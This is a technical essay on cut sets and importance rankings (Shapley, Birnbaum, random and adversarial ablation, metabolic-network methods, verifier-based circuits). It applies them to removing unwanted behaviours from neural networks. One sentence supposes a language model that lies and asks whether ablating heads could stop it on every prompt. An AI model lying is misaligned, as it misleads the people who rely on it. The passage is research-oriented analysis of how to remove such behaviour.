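In the toy example, the choice of q changes only the gaps between the scores. A's Birnbaum importance is 11 times B's at q = 0.1 and three times B's at q = 0.5, but A always comes first. For other behaviours, the choice can also change the order. Suppose a behaviour ends when F and G are both missing, or when H is missing along with any two of four other components. At q = 0.1, F has a Birnbaum importance of 0.099 and H only 0.052, because two of the four are rarely missing together. At q = 0.5, F has 0.33 and H has 0.52. Whether F ranks above H therefore depends partly on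 the value of q used in the experiment.

The Shapley value avoids choosing a single q by giving every value equal weight, but this is hard to defend for high values of q in a language model. A model that has lost most of its heads will usually fail any test, whichever component we add or remove. Lambert suggested in 1975 that it might be more appropriate to stop the average short of q = 1. *Linguistically Grounded Analysis of Language Models using Shapley Head Values* (2024) similarly stops removing heads once fewer than half remain, to save time.

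### Estimating importance from random ablations

A researcher can estimate Birnbaum importance at a given q by ablating a random selection of components, running the behaviour test, and repeating this many times. A component's estimated importance is the failure rate in the trials that removed it minus the failure rate in the trials that kept it. The same trials can be used for every component. They don't give Fussell-Vesely importance directly, because that depends on the minimal cut sets, which the researcher doesn't yet know.

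The number of trials needed depends heavily on q and on redundancy. With 1,000 trials at q = 0.1, the estimate for B would be about 0.09 with a standard error of 0.04, barely distinguishable from zero. At q = 0.5 it would be about 0.25 with a standard error of 0.03. Suppose A has four backups instead of two, any one of which is enough. Each backup matters only when A is present and the other three backups are missing, so its importance is q³(1 − q), which is 0.0009 at q = 0.1 and 0.0625 at q = 0.5. Getting an estimate two standard errors above zero takes about five million trials at q = 0.1 and about a thousand at q = 0.5. Redundant components are much easier to detect at a high q, if the model still works well enough to test.

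Published studies that remove a fixed fraction of components have kept that fraction low. Shah, Ilyas and Mądry (2024), in *Decomposing and Editing Predictions by Modeling Model Computation*, removed a random 5% or 10% of the components of image classifiers and fitted a linear regression to the results. If removals are independent, each regression coefficient converges on the component's Birnbaum importance with q equal to the fraction removed, or on its graded equivalent if the outcome is a number. The smallest network had 2,306 components and took 50,000 ablations, and the largest had 82,944 and took 200,000. At every fraction tested, the fitted scores predicted the effects of new joint ablations better than single-ablation scores did.

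*See What I See, Know What I Think* (2026) applies the same approach to a language model that passes its internal state to a second model. It ranks 1,152 heads using 200 random ablations, each removing about 5% of the heads. Any given pair is removed together in about one ablation in 400, so there is roughly a 60% chance that none of the 200 removes both. The data would then contain no direct evidence about a pair like B and C. The paper describes its additive scores as a ranking heuristic and does not assume that heads act independently.

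Shapley values take more computation, because the model must be tested after every removal in each random order. Dixit, Fakhar and colleagues (2025) estimated them for the 256 experts of Mixtral 8x7B in *Who Does What in Deep Learning?*. Each layer has eight alternative MLP blocks, called experts, and the model uses two of them for each token. Sampling 1,000 orders requires up to 256,000 ablations, and the analysis took just under nine days on one A100 processor.

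*Neuron Shapley* (Ghorbani and Zou, 2020) reduced the computation needed by concentrating on components whose place in the top group was still uncertain. In an image classifier with 2,976 filters, which are groups of neurons that detect the same pattern across an image, this cut the samples needed from around 100,000 per filter to under 10,000 for most filters. Treating the network as having failed once its performance fell below a threshold reduced the computation by roughly another factor of ten.

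### What the rankings found, and what they leave out

These rankings find components that matter. Ghorbani and Zou ranked the 17,216 filters in Inception-v3, an image classifier. Removing the top 10 lowered its accuracy from 74% to 38%, and removing the top 20 lowered it to 8%, while removing 20 random filters changed nothing. Dixit and colleagues ranked Mixtral's experts by their contribution to arithmetic and tested the model on school maths problems, where it normally scored about 65%. Removing the 70 lowest-ranked experts lowered accuracy by 14%, about as much as removing a single high-ranked one, and removing the top 40 lowered it to zero.

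The advantage of Shapley rankings over methods that need less compute varies. *Shapley Head Pruning* (2022) removes heads from multilingual models, starting with those that contribute least. Averaged over all stages of pruning, its best Shapley ranking beat random order by 5.8 points but a gradient-based ranking by only 0.6. Its lead over the gradient ranking reached 12.2 points with 44% of the model's capacity left, but the gradient ranking did better once more than 80% of heads were gone. Performance also rose slightly over the first six removals, so these models are not monotone. In such a model, a head that supports a behaviour in some combinations and suppresses it in others can score near zero because the effects cancel in the average.

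Even in a monotone system, the top k components need not form a cut set. Suppose a behaviour needs only one of two routes. The first route needs both J and K, and the second needs all of L, M and N. J and K have the highest scores on all three measures at every q between 0 and 1. Their Shapley values are 0.3 each, compared with 0.133 for each of the others. But removing J and K disables only the first route, so the behaviour remains. Each of the six minimal cut sets contains one component from each route, such as {J, L}, and a researcher who removed only the top two components would miss all six.

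Tied scores cause the same problem. Marichal and Mathonet calculate Shapley values for a five-component "bridge", two parallel routes joined by a link. The four outer components score 7/30 each and the link scores 1/15. Only two of the six pairs of outer components are cut sets, and the scores don't show which. Dixit and colleagues acknowledge that individual contributions don't reveal overlapping functions, and suggest also measuring interactions between pairs.

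If removing the top k components ends the behaviour, some of them may still be unnecessary. Mixtral's top 40 experts are a cut set for solving the maths problems, but the experiment doesn't show whether removing ten of them would have been enough. To find out, a researcher could restore the components one at a time, leaving each one restored if the behaviour stays gone and ablating it again otherwise. For a monotone behaviour, the components still ablated at the end form a minimal cut set, though perhaps not the smallest. The search could also start from any random trial that ends the behaviour.

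A component may also score highly because the whole model depends on it. One of Mixtral's early experts ranked highly for arithmetic, language identification and factual recall, and removing it lowered average accuracy across these tasks by 16%. Ghorbani and Zou excluded such components when they looked for filters specific to one class of image, such as zebras. They set aside the 20% of filters that contributed most to overall accuracy, then ranked the rest by their contribution to recognising that class. Removing the top 40 sharply reduced the network's ability to recognise the class but left its overall accuracy intact.

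## Metabolic networks: cutting one function while keeping another

Biologists who study metabolism also have to deal with components that everything depends on. A change that stops a bacterium from making an unwanted by-product may also kill the bacterium. They have therefore defined cut sets to require that useful functions survive, and they can find the smallest such sets in networks with thousands of reactions.

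A cell's metabolism is the network of chemical reactions that turns nutrients into energy and new cell material. Nobody designed it, and parts of it are highly redundant. In *Minimal cut sets in metabolic networks*, Klamt, Zanghellini and von Kamp (2025) trace this use of cut sets to a 2004 paper by Klamt and Gilles, who looked for reactions that must be blocked together to stop a target reaction, such as the one that represents growth. The components are reactions, and researchers usually remove one by deleting the gene for an enzyme it needs.

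For many organisms, biologists know how many molecules of each substance every reaction uses and produces, which is called its stoichiometry. They put these numbers in a matrix N, with a row for each substance and a column for each reaction, and assume a steady state, in which the cell makes each internal substance exactly as fast as it uses it:

N r = 0,

where r lists the rates of the reactions. The rate of a one-way reaction can't be negative. A cut set is then a set of reactions with the following property: if their rates are all zero, the target reaction's rate is zero in every remaining solution.

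These equations replace the gates of a fault tree. A reaction that needs two ingredients stops if either runs out, and in a steady state it also stops if nothing uses up its by-products. The model is monotone by construction, because fixing another rate at zero can only remove solutions and so never restores a blocked function.

### A network with four reactions

Consider a cell with one internal substance, A:

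- R1 takes up a nutrient and turns it into A.
- R2 turns A into an unwanted by-product.
- R3 turns A into the same by-product in a different way.
- R4 turns A into new cell material.

The steady state requires r₁ = r₂ + r₃ + r₄. Two pathways produce the by-product, {R1, R2} and {R1, R3}, so its minimal cut sets are the minimal hitting sets of these pathways, {R1} and {R2, R3}. Blocking R1 also stops growth, because r₁ = 0 forces the other three rates to zero. Blocking R2 and R3 leaves r₁ = r₄, so the cell can still grow.

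Hädicke and Klamt (2011) introduced constrained cut sets in *Computing complex metabolic intervention strategies using constrained minimal cut sets*. A constrained cut set must break every pathway for the unwanted function and leave at least a chosen number of wanted pathways intact. The only wanted pathway here is {R1, R4}. Cutting R1 breaks it, so {R1} is excluded and {R2, R3} is the only constrained minimal cut set.

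Every constrained minimal cut set is also an ordinary one. If part of it were enough to end the unwanted function, cutting only that part would harm growth no more than cutting the whole set, so the whole set would not be minimal. Biologists can therefore list the ordinary minimal cut sets first and then discard those that kill the cell.

### Why listing the pathways failed

The 2004 algorithm first listed the network's elementary modes, which are minimal sets of reactions that can run together in a steady state. The modes that include the target reaction are its minimal path sets. The algorithm then built hitting sets by adding one reaction at a time to every unfinished candidate, and it quickly ran out of memory. In 2008, Haus and colleagues switched to Berge's algorithm, which goes through the path sets one by one and extends only the candidates that contain no reaction from the current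 one. According to Klamt and colleagues, this reduced time and memory roughly a hundredfold.

That was enough for a 106-reaction model of the central metabolism of the bacterium *E. coli*. Ballerstein, von Kamp and colleagues (2011) give figures for several nutrients in *Minimal cut sets in a metabolic network are elementary modes*. With acetate, the model had 363 pathways to growth and 309 minimal cut sets, and the calculation took under a second. With glucose, it had 21,592 pathways and 4,960 minimal cut sets, and the calculation took three minutes. The network was the same in both cases, so a cell's cut sets depend on its nutrients, much as a language model's may depend on its prompts.

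Genome-scale models are meant to cover an organism's whole metabolism and can have thousands of reactions. They usually have far too many pathways to list, and testing combinations of reactions directly is also impractical. Klamt and colleagues calculate that a network of 2,000 reactions has 2.65 × 10¹⁴ groups of five, which would take more than 8,400 years to test at a thousand per second.

### Finding the smallest sets first

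Ballerstein and colleagues found a way to find cut sets without first finding the pathways. They used the Farkas lemma, a 1902 result about systems of linear equations and inequalities. If such a system has no solution, some weighted combination of its equations and inequalities gives a contradiction. A cut set leaves the system with no solution in which the target reaction runs, so every cut set has a corresponding contradiction. A computer can therefore find cut sets by searching for the weights instead of the pathways.

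The weights are easier to understand as values assigned to the substances. In the four-reaction network, let the by-product be worth 1, the nutrient and cell material 0, and A some value p. Each run of R1 then adds p to the total value, each run of R2 or R3 adds 1 − p, and each run of R4 adds −p. Since A never accumulates, the total value added equals the amount of by-product made. If we cut every reaction that adds a positive amount, the total can't be positive, so the cell can't make the by-product. At p = 1 only R1 adds a positive amount, which gives the cut set {R1}. At p = 0 only R2 and R3 do, which gives {R2, R3}. Other values of p give {R1} again or sets that are not minimal.

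Ballerstein and colleagues write this search as a "dual" network, in which reactions and substances swap roles. The minimal cut sets of the original network are among the elementary modes of the dual. Listing them all this way took 189 seconds for growth on glucose, compared with 181 for the older method.

The benefit came when von Kamp and Klamt (2014), in *Enumeration of Smallest Intervention Strategies in Genome-Scale Metabolic Networks*, stopped trying to list everything. Their method has five steps:

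1. Write down the network's equations, merging reactions that always run in a fixed ratio.
2. Describe the unwanted behaviour, and any behaviour to preserve, with linear inequalities.
3. Form the dual system, and give each reaction a yes-or-no variable for whether it is cut.
4. Find every solution with one cut, then every solution with two, and so on. After each size, add a rule for each set found that at least one of its members must stay uncut, which excludes larger sets that contain it.
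5. Translate the solutions back into reactions, and check whether the wanted behaviour is still possible after each set of cuts.

Step 4 uses integer programming, a kind of optimisation in which some variables must be whole numbers. The solver can rule out large groups of combinations at once by showing that none of them satisfies the constraints.

Von Kamp and Klamt applied the method to a genome-scale model of *E. coli* with 2,382 reactions and 1,668 internal substances. They counted growth as lost if it fell to 1% of its maximum or less. After simplification, the model had 816 reactions or groups of reactions that could be cut, and there are about 3 trillion ways to choose five of them.

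| Cuts | Minimal cut sets for growth | Computing time |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 277 | 11 seconds |
| 2 | 96 | 39 seconds |
| 3 | 247 | 17 minutes |
| 4 | 402 | 18.5 hours |
| 5 | 1,464 | 17 days |

An earlier program needed 91 minutes for the pairs and had found only 226 of the 247 triples when numerical problems stopped it after more than 75 hours. The numbers in the table also depend on the test. When von Kamp and Klamt counted any growth as survival and dropped the limits on glucose uptake and energy use, they found 1,933 sets of up to five cuts instead of 2,486.

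Searching by size is a slow way to get a complete list. For the small *E. coli* model on glucose, the new method took 21 minutes to find all 4,960 sets, seven times as long as the older method. But it found the 423 sets with up to four cuts in 4 seconds, while the older method took 44. Programs have continued to improve, and many now search for sets of genes instead of reactions. *A fast method for extracting essential and synthetic lethality genes* reports finding all 889 minimal sets of up to four genes in a newer *E. coli* model in about three minutes.

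### Most cut sets fail the second requirement

Von Kamp and Klamt also looked for ways to make *E. coli* produce ethanol, a biofuel, from glucose without oxygen. The cuts had to block every steady state that yielded less than 1.4 molecules of ethanol per molecule of glucose, out of a possible 2, while still allowing the cell to grow. A cell with these cuts can grow only if it also makes ethanol, so natural selection for faster growth can raise ethanol production too.

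They found 185,302 minimal cut sets of up to seven reactions that ended the unwanted behaviour, but only 8,342 of these allowed growth. Across four versions of the task, with different limits on glucose uptake and different target yields, between 1.3% and 6% of the sets allowed growth. Cutting off the glucose supply is the equivalent of {R1}, since it ends every low-yield state by starving the cell.

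The smallest constrained sets had three cuts in three of the versions and five in the other. They weren't necessarily the best, because in the version that von Kamp and Klamt analysed in detail, the sets with three cuts left the cells growing slowly, and faster growth required at least six cuts. An engineer with a full list of the sets up to a given size can compare such trade-offs instead of accepting the first set found.

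### Do the predictions hold in living cells?

In *Modellbasiertes Metabolic Engineering zur Optimierung der Itaconatproduktion in Escherichia coli* (2018), Harder describes testing a computed cut set in *E. coli* that had been given a gene for making itaconic acid, a raw material for polymers. The team chose one of 945 computed sets and made the changes in stages. During this work, the cells began to release different by-products, first pyruvate and later glutamate, and the team revised the model to include them. The final strain made 0.77 molecules of itaconic acid per molecule of glucose, then the highest yield reported for an organism that doesn't naturally make it. The plan had required growth to depend strictly on production, but the final strain did not meet this requirement, and Harder concludes that doing so would take further changes.

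Banerjee, Eng and colleagues (2020), in *Genome-scale metabolic rewiring improves titers rates and yields*, worked with another bacterium, *Pseudomonas putida*, and a blue pigment, indigoidine. Of 63 computed sets, they considered only one feasible. It required blocking 14 reactions, which corresponded to 16 genes. Earlier experiments had shown that the cell couldn't live without two of those genes, so the team left those two alone and suppressed the other 14 instead of deleting them. Only nine showed reduced activity, and the best reduction was about half. The strain still reached about 50% of the theoretical maximum yield. It also grew less well on two other nutrients, as the model had predicted. These results are good evidence that the model had identified useful targets, but they don't test the cut set itself, because most of the reactions were probably still running to some extent.

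These results don't provide a success rate, because each team picked one promising set from dozens or hundreds and adapted it to what the cells could tolerate. Many computed sets can't be carried out, because one enzyme may catalyse several reactions and several enzymes may catalyse the same one. In one comparison that Klamt and colleagues cite, only 7% of the reaction sets were feasible at the level of genes.

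Von Kamp and Klamt point out that if the network model is correct, the cuts are guaranteed to block the unwanted behaviour. They may not preserve the wanted behaviour, because the remaining pathways may not have enough capacity or the cell's regulation may keep them switched off. Klamt and colleagues therefore recommend making a few changes at a time, measuring how the cells respond and updating the model.

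### What carries over to language models

Searching by size also works for attention heads, but it requires testing groups one at a time. Von Kamp and Klamt's solver handled 3 trillion combinations without testing each one.

For a language model, the second requirement becomes a second behaviour test, for abilities that should survive. Without this requirement, at least 94% of the cut sets in the ethanol task would have been useless. Checking all the sets took less than seven minutes in each version, because each check was a small linear problem. In a language model, each check means running benchmarks on an ablated model, so it makes sense to check only sets already found to end the unwanted behaviour.

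A developer would need a much higher standard for survival, though. Von Kamp and Klamt accepted a growth rate of 0.001 per hour, at which a bacterial population takes about a month to double. A developer would want nearly all of a model's abilities to stay close to full strength.

Filtering minimal cut sets could also miss good options. An extra cut never helps the wanted function in a metabolic model, but ablating one more head in a language model might repair an ability that the first few ablations damaged. The larger set would then have fewer side effects, but a search limited to minimal cut sets would miss it.

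The guarantee doesn't carry over to language models either. A metabolic cut set rules out the unwanted function in every steady state the equations allow, while an ablation experiment covers only the prompts tested. The Farkas lemma applies to metabolic networks because their equations are linear. A language model's attention patterns and neuron activations are nonlinear functions of their inputs, so the lemma can't prove that a behaviour is gone. A proof for a neural network has to account for those nonlinear steps directly.

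## Small image classifiers: circuits and cut sets with proofs

Such proofs are possible for small networks. A neural network verifier is a program that tries to prove something about a network's output for every input in a region. In *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability*, Itamar Hadad, Guy Katz and Shahaf Bassan use a verifier to find circuits in image classifiers and prove them faithful. They also search for cut sets, under a different name, which are groups of parts such that every faithful circuit includes at least one part from the group.

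Their networks use ReLU neurons, which pass on a positive input unchanged and output 0 for a negative one, so each neuron has two linear cases. The verifier computes upper and lower limits on every activation, layer by layer. A neuron whose input can't change sign within the region needs only one case. If the limits on the final output are too loose to settle the question, the verifier picks a neuron whose input could still have either sign, splits it into its two cases, and computes tighter limits for each. The number of cases can double with every split, so verifying large networks takes too long.

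### Faithful on every nearby image

Hadad and colleagues call a circuit faithful if its output stays close to that of the full network. For a classifier, they compare the scores that the two give to the correct class:

|circuit's score − full network's score| ≤ δ,

where δ is a fixed tolerance. The inequality has to hold for every image that differs from a sample image by no more than a small amount in each pixel, with zeros in place of every part outside the circuit. To check this, they put a copy of the circuit next to the full network, feed both the same image, and ask the verifier to prove that the scores never differ by more than δ.

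They found the circuits by greedy search, which starts with the whole network, goes through the parts from the last layer to the first, and drops a part whenever the rest is still faithful. One version tested faithfulness only on three sample images. The other dropped a part only when the verifier could prove faithfulness for the whole region around those images. The parts were neurons in the network for handwritten digits (MNIST) and filters in the other three, which handle small photographs (CIFAR-10), German traffic signs (GTSRB) and runway images for taxiing aircraft (TaxiNet).

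| Network | Parts | Circuit size, sampled | Circuit size, certified | Sampled circuits faithful across the region | Time, sampled | Time, certified |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 72 | 16.5 | 19.2 | 46.5% | 0.23 s | 2,971 s |
| MNIST | 34 | 12.6 | 15.8 | 19.2% | 0.31 s | 612 s |
| GTSRB | 48 | 28.9 | 29.6 | 27.6% | 0.11 s | 991 s |
| TaxiNet | 8 | 5.8 | 6.8 | 9.5% | 0.01 s | 180 s |

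(The paper also gives the number of MNIST neurons as 31, but its layers of 13, 11 and 10 add up to 34.)

All the certified circuits are faithful across the region by construction, because the search never drops a part without a proof. The more informative results are that most of the sampled circuits fail and that the certified ones are only slightly larger. But a certified circuit for CIFAR-10 took about 50 minutes to find, roughly 13,000 times as long as a sampled one.

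The results depend on the size of the region and on the test used. When the permitted change per pixel on MNIST rose from 0.005 to 0.05, the share of sampled circuits that were faithful fell from 46% to zero, and the certified circuits grew from 14.5 neurons to 28.8. Under a different test, which required only that the correct class keep at least half its lead over the runner-up, the certified circuits had 12.0 neurons instead of 15.8.

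Results on samples can also differ from proofs over all inputs when researchers remove a classifier's inputs instead of its internal parts. *Less Is Harder Than More* (Simas, 2026) studied a digit classifier that reads an image as 16 blocks with four possible values each. Eleven blocks were enough to preserve its predictions on 510 held-out images, but fifteen were needed to preserve them on all 4.3 billion possible images.

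### A gentle kind of removal

Removed parts can be set to values other than zero. In a second test, Hadad and colleagues keep the image fixed and let the removed parts take any values they would have on some nearby image. Of the MNIST circuits found by setting removed parts to zero, 58.0% passed, as did 55.7% of those found by setting them to their average activations. On CIFAR-10 the figures were 46.4% and 33.3%, excluding the 31% of cases in which the verifier ran out of time.

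This test covers every replacement value, but only within a narrow range. On MNIST, each pixel of the nearby image could differ by at most 0.01, so a "removed" neuron kept nearly its normal value. That probably explains why the certified circuits averaged 17.0 neurons, fewer than the 20.0 found by replacing neurons' values with zeros. With a limit of 0.05, the average rose to 23.2. In a later experiment, one circuit was empty because every neuron could take its value from a slightly different image without changing the score by more than δ.

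If a group of parts breaks faithfulness under this test, its activations can't change even slightly without affecting the output. The network might still classify the image correctly if we removed that group, and it might fail if we removed a group that passed. Testing a wider range of activations would be closer to ablation but would make the proofs harder.

### Four grades of minimality

Researchers usually want the smallest faithful circuit, but "minimal" can mean several things. Hadad and colleagues distinguish four grades, from weakest to strongest:

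- **Quasi-minimal:** at least one part is indispensable, meaning that the circuit stops being faithful without it.
- **Locally minimal:** every part is indispensable when we remove one at a time.
- **Subset-minimal:** removing any group of parts, of any size, makes the circuit unfaithful.
- **Cardinally minimal:** no faithful circuit in the network has fewer parts.

A minimal path set is subset-minimal, and the smallest path set is cardinally minimal.

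They illustrate the difference with a network of six nodes and two inputs, x₁ and x₂, each 0 or 1. The network combines its nodes with XOR (written ⊕), which gives 1 if an odd number of its inputs are 1. The nodes are

v₁ = x₂, v₂ = v₃ = x₁, v₄ = v₅ = x₁ ⊕ x₂, v₆ = x₂ ⊕ x₂ = 0.

Two equal values cancel under XOR, so v₂ cancels v₃, v₄ cancels v₅, and the output is x₂. A circuit is faithful if it also outputs x₂ for every input when removed nodes are set to 0.

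The full set of six nodes is only quasi-minimal, because v₁ is indispensable but v₆ is not. (The paper gives the first five nodes as its example of this grade, but each of those five is indispensable, so they are locally minimal too.) The circuit {v₁, v₂, v₃} is locally minimal, because removing v₁ alone makes it output 0, and removing v₂ or v₃ alone makes it output x₁ ⊕ x₂. But we can remove v₂ and v₃ together, because they cancel each other and v₁ is faithful alone. The circuit {v₂, v₄} is subset-minimal, because it outputs x₁ ⊕ x₁ ⊕ x₂ = x₂ and neither node is faithful alone. But it isn't the smallest circuit, which is {v₁}.

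Stronger grades of minimality take more tests. For a network with n parts, a binary search finds a quasi-minimal circuit in about log₂ n tests. One pass of greedy search takes n tests. Repeating the passes until no single part can be removed guarantees local minimality, but takes up to about n²/2 tests. Neither version of greedy search guarantees subset-minimality in general, because both remove only one part at a time.

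If the test is monotone, however, one greedy pass is enough to find a subset-minimal circuit. If the search can't remove a part from a circuit, it then can't remove that part after the circuit shrinks either, so it needs to check each part only once. Finding the smallest circuit still requires another method.

### Blocking sets

Hadad and colleagues look for the smallest circuit through its cut sets. They define a blocking set as a group of parts such that no circuit without them is faithful. In other words, removing the group ends faithfulness, whatever else we remove. For a monotone test, they prove two statements:

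- The smallest hitting set for all the blocking sets is the smallest faithful circuit.
- The smallest hitting set for all the faithful circuits is the smallest blocking set.

This is the relation between path sets and cut sets in the fish doorbell, with "faithful" in place of "the lock opens". Its practical value is that blocking sets may be small even when circuits are large, so a search that starts with small groups can find them early. The algorithm works as follows:

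1. Remove each part on its own from the full network, and record those whose removal ends faithfulness.
2. Find the smallest hitting set for the blocking sets recorded so far.
3. If the hitting set is a faithful circuit, stop, because no smaller one exists.
4. Otherwise, repeat with pairs, then with groups of three, skipping any group that contains a known blocking set.

Step 3 is valid because a faithful circuit must contain a member of every blocking set, including those not yet recorded. The size of the smallest set that hits every recorded blocking set is therefore a lower bound on the size of any faithful circuit, even if that set isn't faithful.

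For example, the test for the reactor cooling system is whether it still cools. Removing one part at a time gives the blocking sets {V} and {B}. Their smallest hitting set is {V, B}, so every working system has at least two parts. These two parts alone don't cool the reactor because they don't include a pump. The only pair left to test is {P1, P2}, which is also a blocking set. The smallest hitting set is now {V, B, P1} or {V, B, P2}, and either works, so the smallest path set has three parts.

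Finding a smallest hitting set is a hard problem in general, but standard optimisation software often solves it quickly. The verifier takes most of the time. A network of 34 neurons has 6,579 possible groups of one, two or three neurons. Hadad and colleagues ran the algorithm on 50 MNIST images with a limit of three neurons per group and 30 seconds per proof. The proofs are independent, so 14 processes could share the work.

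None of the circuits from greedy search was smaller than the bound for its image, and some matched it exactly. Some of the hitting sets were also faithful circuits. If the test was monotone, those circuits are the smallest possible, which greedy search alone can't establish.

### When the test is monotone

Step 1 relies on monotonicity because we would otherwise have to try every circuit made from the remaining parts to show that a group is a blocking set. With a monotone test, we need to try only the largest one, the full network without the group. If that circuit isn't faithful, no circuit inside it is either.

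The XOR network breaks this rule. Removing any one of v₁ to v₅ from the full network changes the output, so step 1 records five blocking sets with one member each. Their smallest hitting set is {v₁, v₂, v₃, v₄, v₅}. This circuit is faithful, so the algorithm stops and reports that the smallest circuit has five nodes, although v₁ alone is enough. The actual minimal blocking sets are {v₁, v₂, v₃} and {v₁, v₄, v₅}. A greedy search that goes from v₆ to v₁ also ends with these five nodes. A greedy circuit that matches the bound is therefore no evidence that the test is monotone, since here both give the same wrong size.

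Hadad and colleagues prove that their test is monotone under these conditions:

- The test varies the image and the replacement values at the same time.
- The region that supplies the replacement values contains the region of images.
- Activations can mix freely. If some parts take their values from one image in the region and others take theirs from another, there must be a single image in the region that produces the same combination.

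A part added to a circuit responds to the current image instead of taking a replacement value. If activations can mix freely, the test of the smaller circuit already covered the resulting combination, so the larger circuit passes whenever the smaller one does.

The last condition is very hard to meet because, in a layered network, the activations in one layer determine those in the next. Values for two layers taken from different images therefore won't usually match any single image. A network whose parts span several layers, such as the MNIST one, meets the condition exactly only if the later layers' activations stay constant across the region. The paper reports no check of this condition on its networks. A test can still be monotone without meeting it. The lower bounds and the claim that greedy search reaches subset-minimal circuits depend on the condition, but the proofs that the circuits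 are faithful don't.

### From faithfulness to a behaviour

These are the most rigorous results on cut sets in neural networks so far, but they concern small vision models. Verifiers can handle some networks with millions of parameters, but transformers remain difficult for them. Language models have billions of parameters, and a region of similar prompts is harder to define than a region of similar images.

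The test also measures how closely a circuit matches the network's output, not whether a dangerous behaviour is present. For example, a circuit is unfaithful if its score for the correct class is much higher than the network's, even though it still recognises the image.

More importantly, the two uses need different evidence. A single nearby image on which the scores differ too much shows that a circuit is unfaithful, which is enough to establish a blocking set. But a developer who ablates a few heads to stop a model from lying wants to know that it won't lie on any prompt. That requires a separate proof for each proposed cut set, covering all the prompts in question.

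### Removed parts can cancel out

The XOR network is artificial, but cancellation also happens in language models. In *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026) split the weights of a small four-layer language model into about 10,000 active pieces and looked for those the model needs to continue "The princess lost" with "her". The full model gives "her" a probability of 0.586. Keeping only six pieces raised this to 0.895, so the six looked like a complete circuit.

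They then let an optimisation procedure, the adversary, restore whichever combination of the removed pieces, wholly or partly, most harmed the prediction. The probability of "her" fell below 0.0005. The six pieces promote "her", but they don't suppress the parts of the model that would predict other words. Removing everything else had removed both those parts and the ones that normally suppress them. This is a clear failure of monotonicity, because a set that was sufficient alone stopped being sufficient when other pieces were restored.

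Pruning can produce behaviours that the model never had. Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025), in *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, trained language models with most of their weights at zero, then pruned them to isolate small circuits for particular tasks. *Weight-Sparse Circuits May Be Interpretable Yet Unfaithful* describes a replication that also tried the pruning method on a nonsense task. After a phrase such as "when rita went to the woods", the pruned model had to continue with "when" if the name was female and "is" if it was male. About 30 nodes were enough for more than 95% accuracy. The real task, choosing between "he" and "she", needed about ten.

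Some of the circuits for real tasks were misleading too. In one task, the model had to choose "him" or "her" for the first of two people in a sentence. The prompts used for pruning always paired a man with a woman, so a circuit could also succeed by choosing the pronoun that didn't match the second person. Many of the pruned circuits did this and failed when both people had the same gender, although the full model got 81% of those prompts right. Part of the problem may be that the model rescales its activations before the final output, which amplifies a weak signal from the few nodes left after pruning.

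### Random and adversarial ablation

As a remedy, Bushnaq and colleagues propose the stricter requirement that the kept parts reproduce the output whichever of the other parts are present. This requirement is monotone by definition. If a set C meets it, so does any larger set that contains C, because every set containing the larger set also contains C.

Researchers cannot test every combination, so they sample them. *Stochastic Parameter Decomposition* (2025) uses random ablations, which can fully or partly remove any selection of the unimportant pieces. Random sampling can miss rare but damaging combinations. With the six pieces for "her", only the adversary found such a combination. Random restoration gave a probability of 0.969, even higher than when everything else was absent.

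Bushnaq and colleagues therefore also pruned the model with the adversary active throughout, which left 150 pieces instead of six. With only those 150 present, the probability of "her" was 1.000, and the adversary could reduce it only to 0.443. The larger circuit is much closer to a path set in a monotone system, though still an imperfect one.

The result of an adversarial test also depends on how long the adversary searches. For Bushnaq and colleagues' decomposition of the whole model, a measure of the output's distance from the original was 0.83 after 20 optimisation steps and 40.2 after 320. Passing such a test is a weaker guarantee than a verifier's proof. Requiring complete success may also be unreasonable, because a strong enough adversary can change the output by combining random noise from unused pieces. Bushnaq and colleagues suggest requiring robustness to the ablations that someone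 might realistically perform.

A researcher can test a proposed cut set in the same way, by ablating it along with other components, chosen at random or adversarially, and checking whether the behaviour returns. In the XOR network, removing v₁ changes the output, but also removing v₃ and v₅ leaves v₂ ⊕ v₄, which restores the original output. The cut set {v₁, v₂, v₃} passes this check because no further removal brings x₂ back.

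A developer who plans to ablate one fixed set and nothing else needs only that set to work, while someone who claims that the set contains a part of every route to the behaviour needs the stricter version. If 30 nodes can be made to perform a nonsense task, an adversary might also build the unwanted behaviour from components that never produced it before. In a large model, there may then be no small set that meets the stricter version.

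### Finding small cut sets is hard in general

Even without an adversary, no efficient method is guaranteed to find small cut sets in every network, unless a long-standing conjecture in computer science is false. In *The Computational Complexity of Circuit Discovery for Inner Interpretability*, Adolfi, Vilas and Wareham (2025) study this problem: given a multilayer perceptron, one input and a number u, find a set of at most u neurons whose removal changes the output, or report that none exists.

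They prove that this problem is NP-complete. Checking a proposed set takes only one run of the network, but an algorithm that always found a set quickly would also give a fast way to solve thousands of other problems, such as scheduling and route planning. Nobody has found a fast general method for these problems, and most computer scientists believe none exists. Replacing activations with a constant or with values from another input doesn't make the problem easier.

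Keeping the network shallow doesn't help either. Adolfi and colleagues show that the problem stays hard relative to depth, the size of the weights and even the size of the set. Testing every set of u neurons in a network of n neurons takes roughly nᵘ runs. The proof implies that, under standard assumptions, every algorithm must show this kind of growth on some networks.

Approximate answers are hard to guarantee too. No efficient algorithm can always find a set within a fixed number of neurons of the smallest one, or get as close to the smallest size in percentage terms as we like. Efficient algorithms that use randomness, or that may fail on a few inputs, can't give the guarantees that Adolfi and colleagues consider either. These results don't rule out every weaker guarantee, such as finding a set at most ten times the size of the smallest.

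Adolfi and colleagues also study blocking sets, which are sets that share a neuron with every sufficient circuit. This problem is at least as hard, and even checking an answer may be difficult because the check involves every sufficient circuit. Finding a quasi-minimal circuit is easy. They suggest that fast circuit-finding methods do this, which would explain why the circuits these methods find often contain unnecessary parts.

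### What hardness means for a trained model

Worst-case results cover every possible network, including ones built to encode a difficult puzzle, so they don't show that any particular trained model is hard to search. Finding small cut sets is also hard for metabolic networks in general, yet von Kamp and Klamt found every set of up to five cuts in a model with more than two thousand reactions. The problem for one input is NP-complete, so researchers can translate it into the standard form that existing solvers accept. Those solvers often work well in practice, though the translation may be too large for a big model.

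Known structure can also make a hard check feasible. Checking whether a classifier can do without one of its inputs is coNP-complete in general, which means that an example can prove the input is necessary, but proving it unnecessary is hard. Simas could still check all 4.3 billion images for the digit classifier, because it was a decision tree. Each branch covers a large block of images with the same prediction, so comparing the branches was enough.

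Trained language models might have structure of their own that makes the search easier. Adolfi and colleagues accept this but think the mixed record of existing methods counts against it. That evidence is fairly weak, because a poor method can fail on an easy problem. It is safer to conclude that a fast search is not guaranteed to find the smallest cut set unless someone identifies a property of the model that guarantees it.

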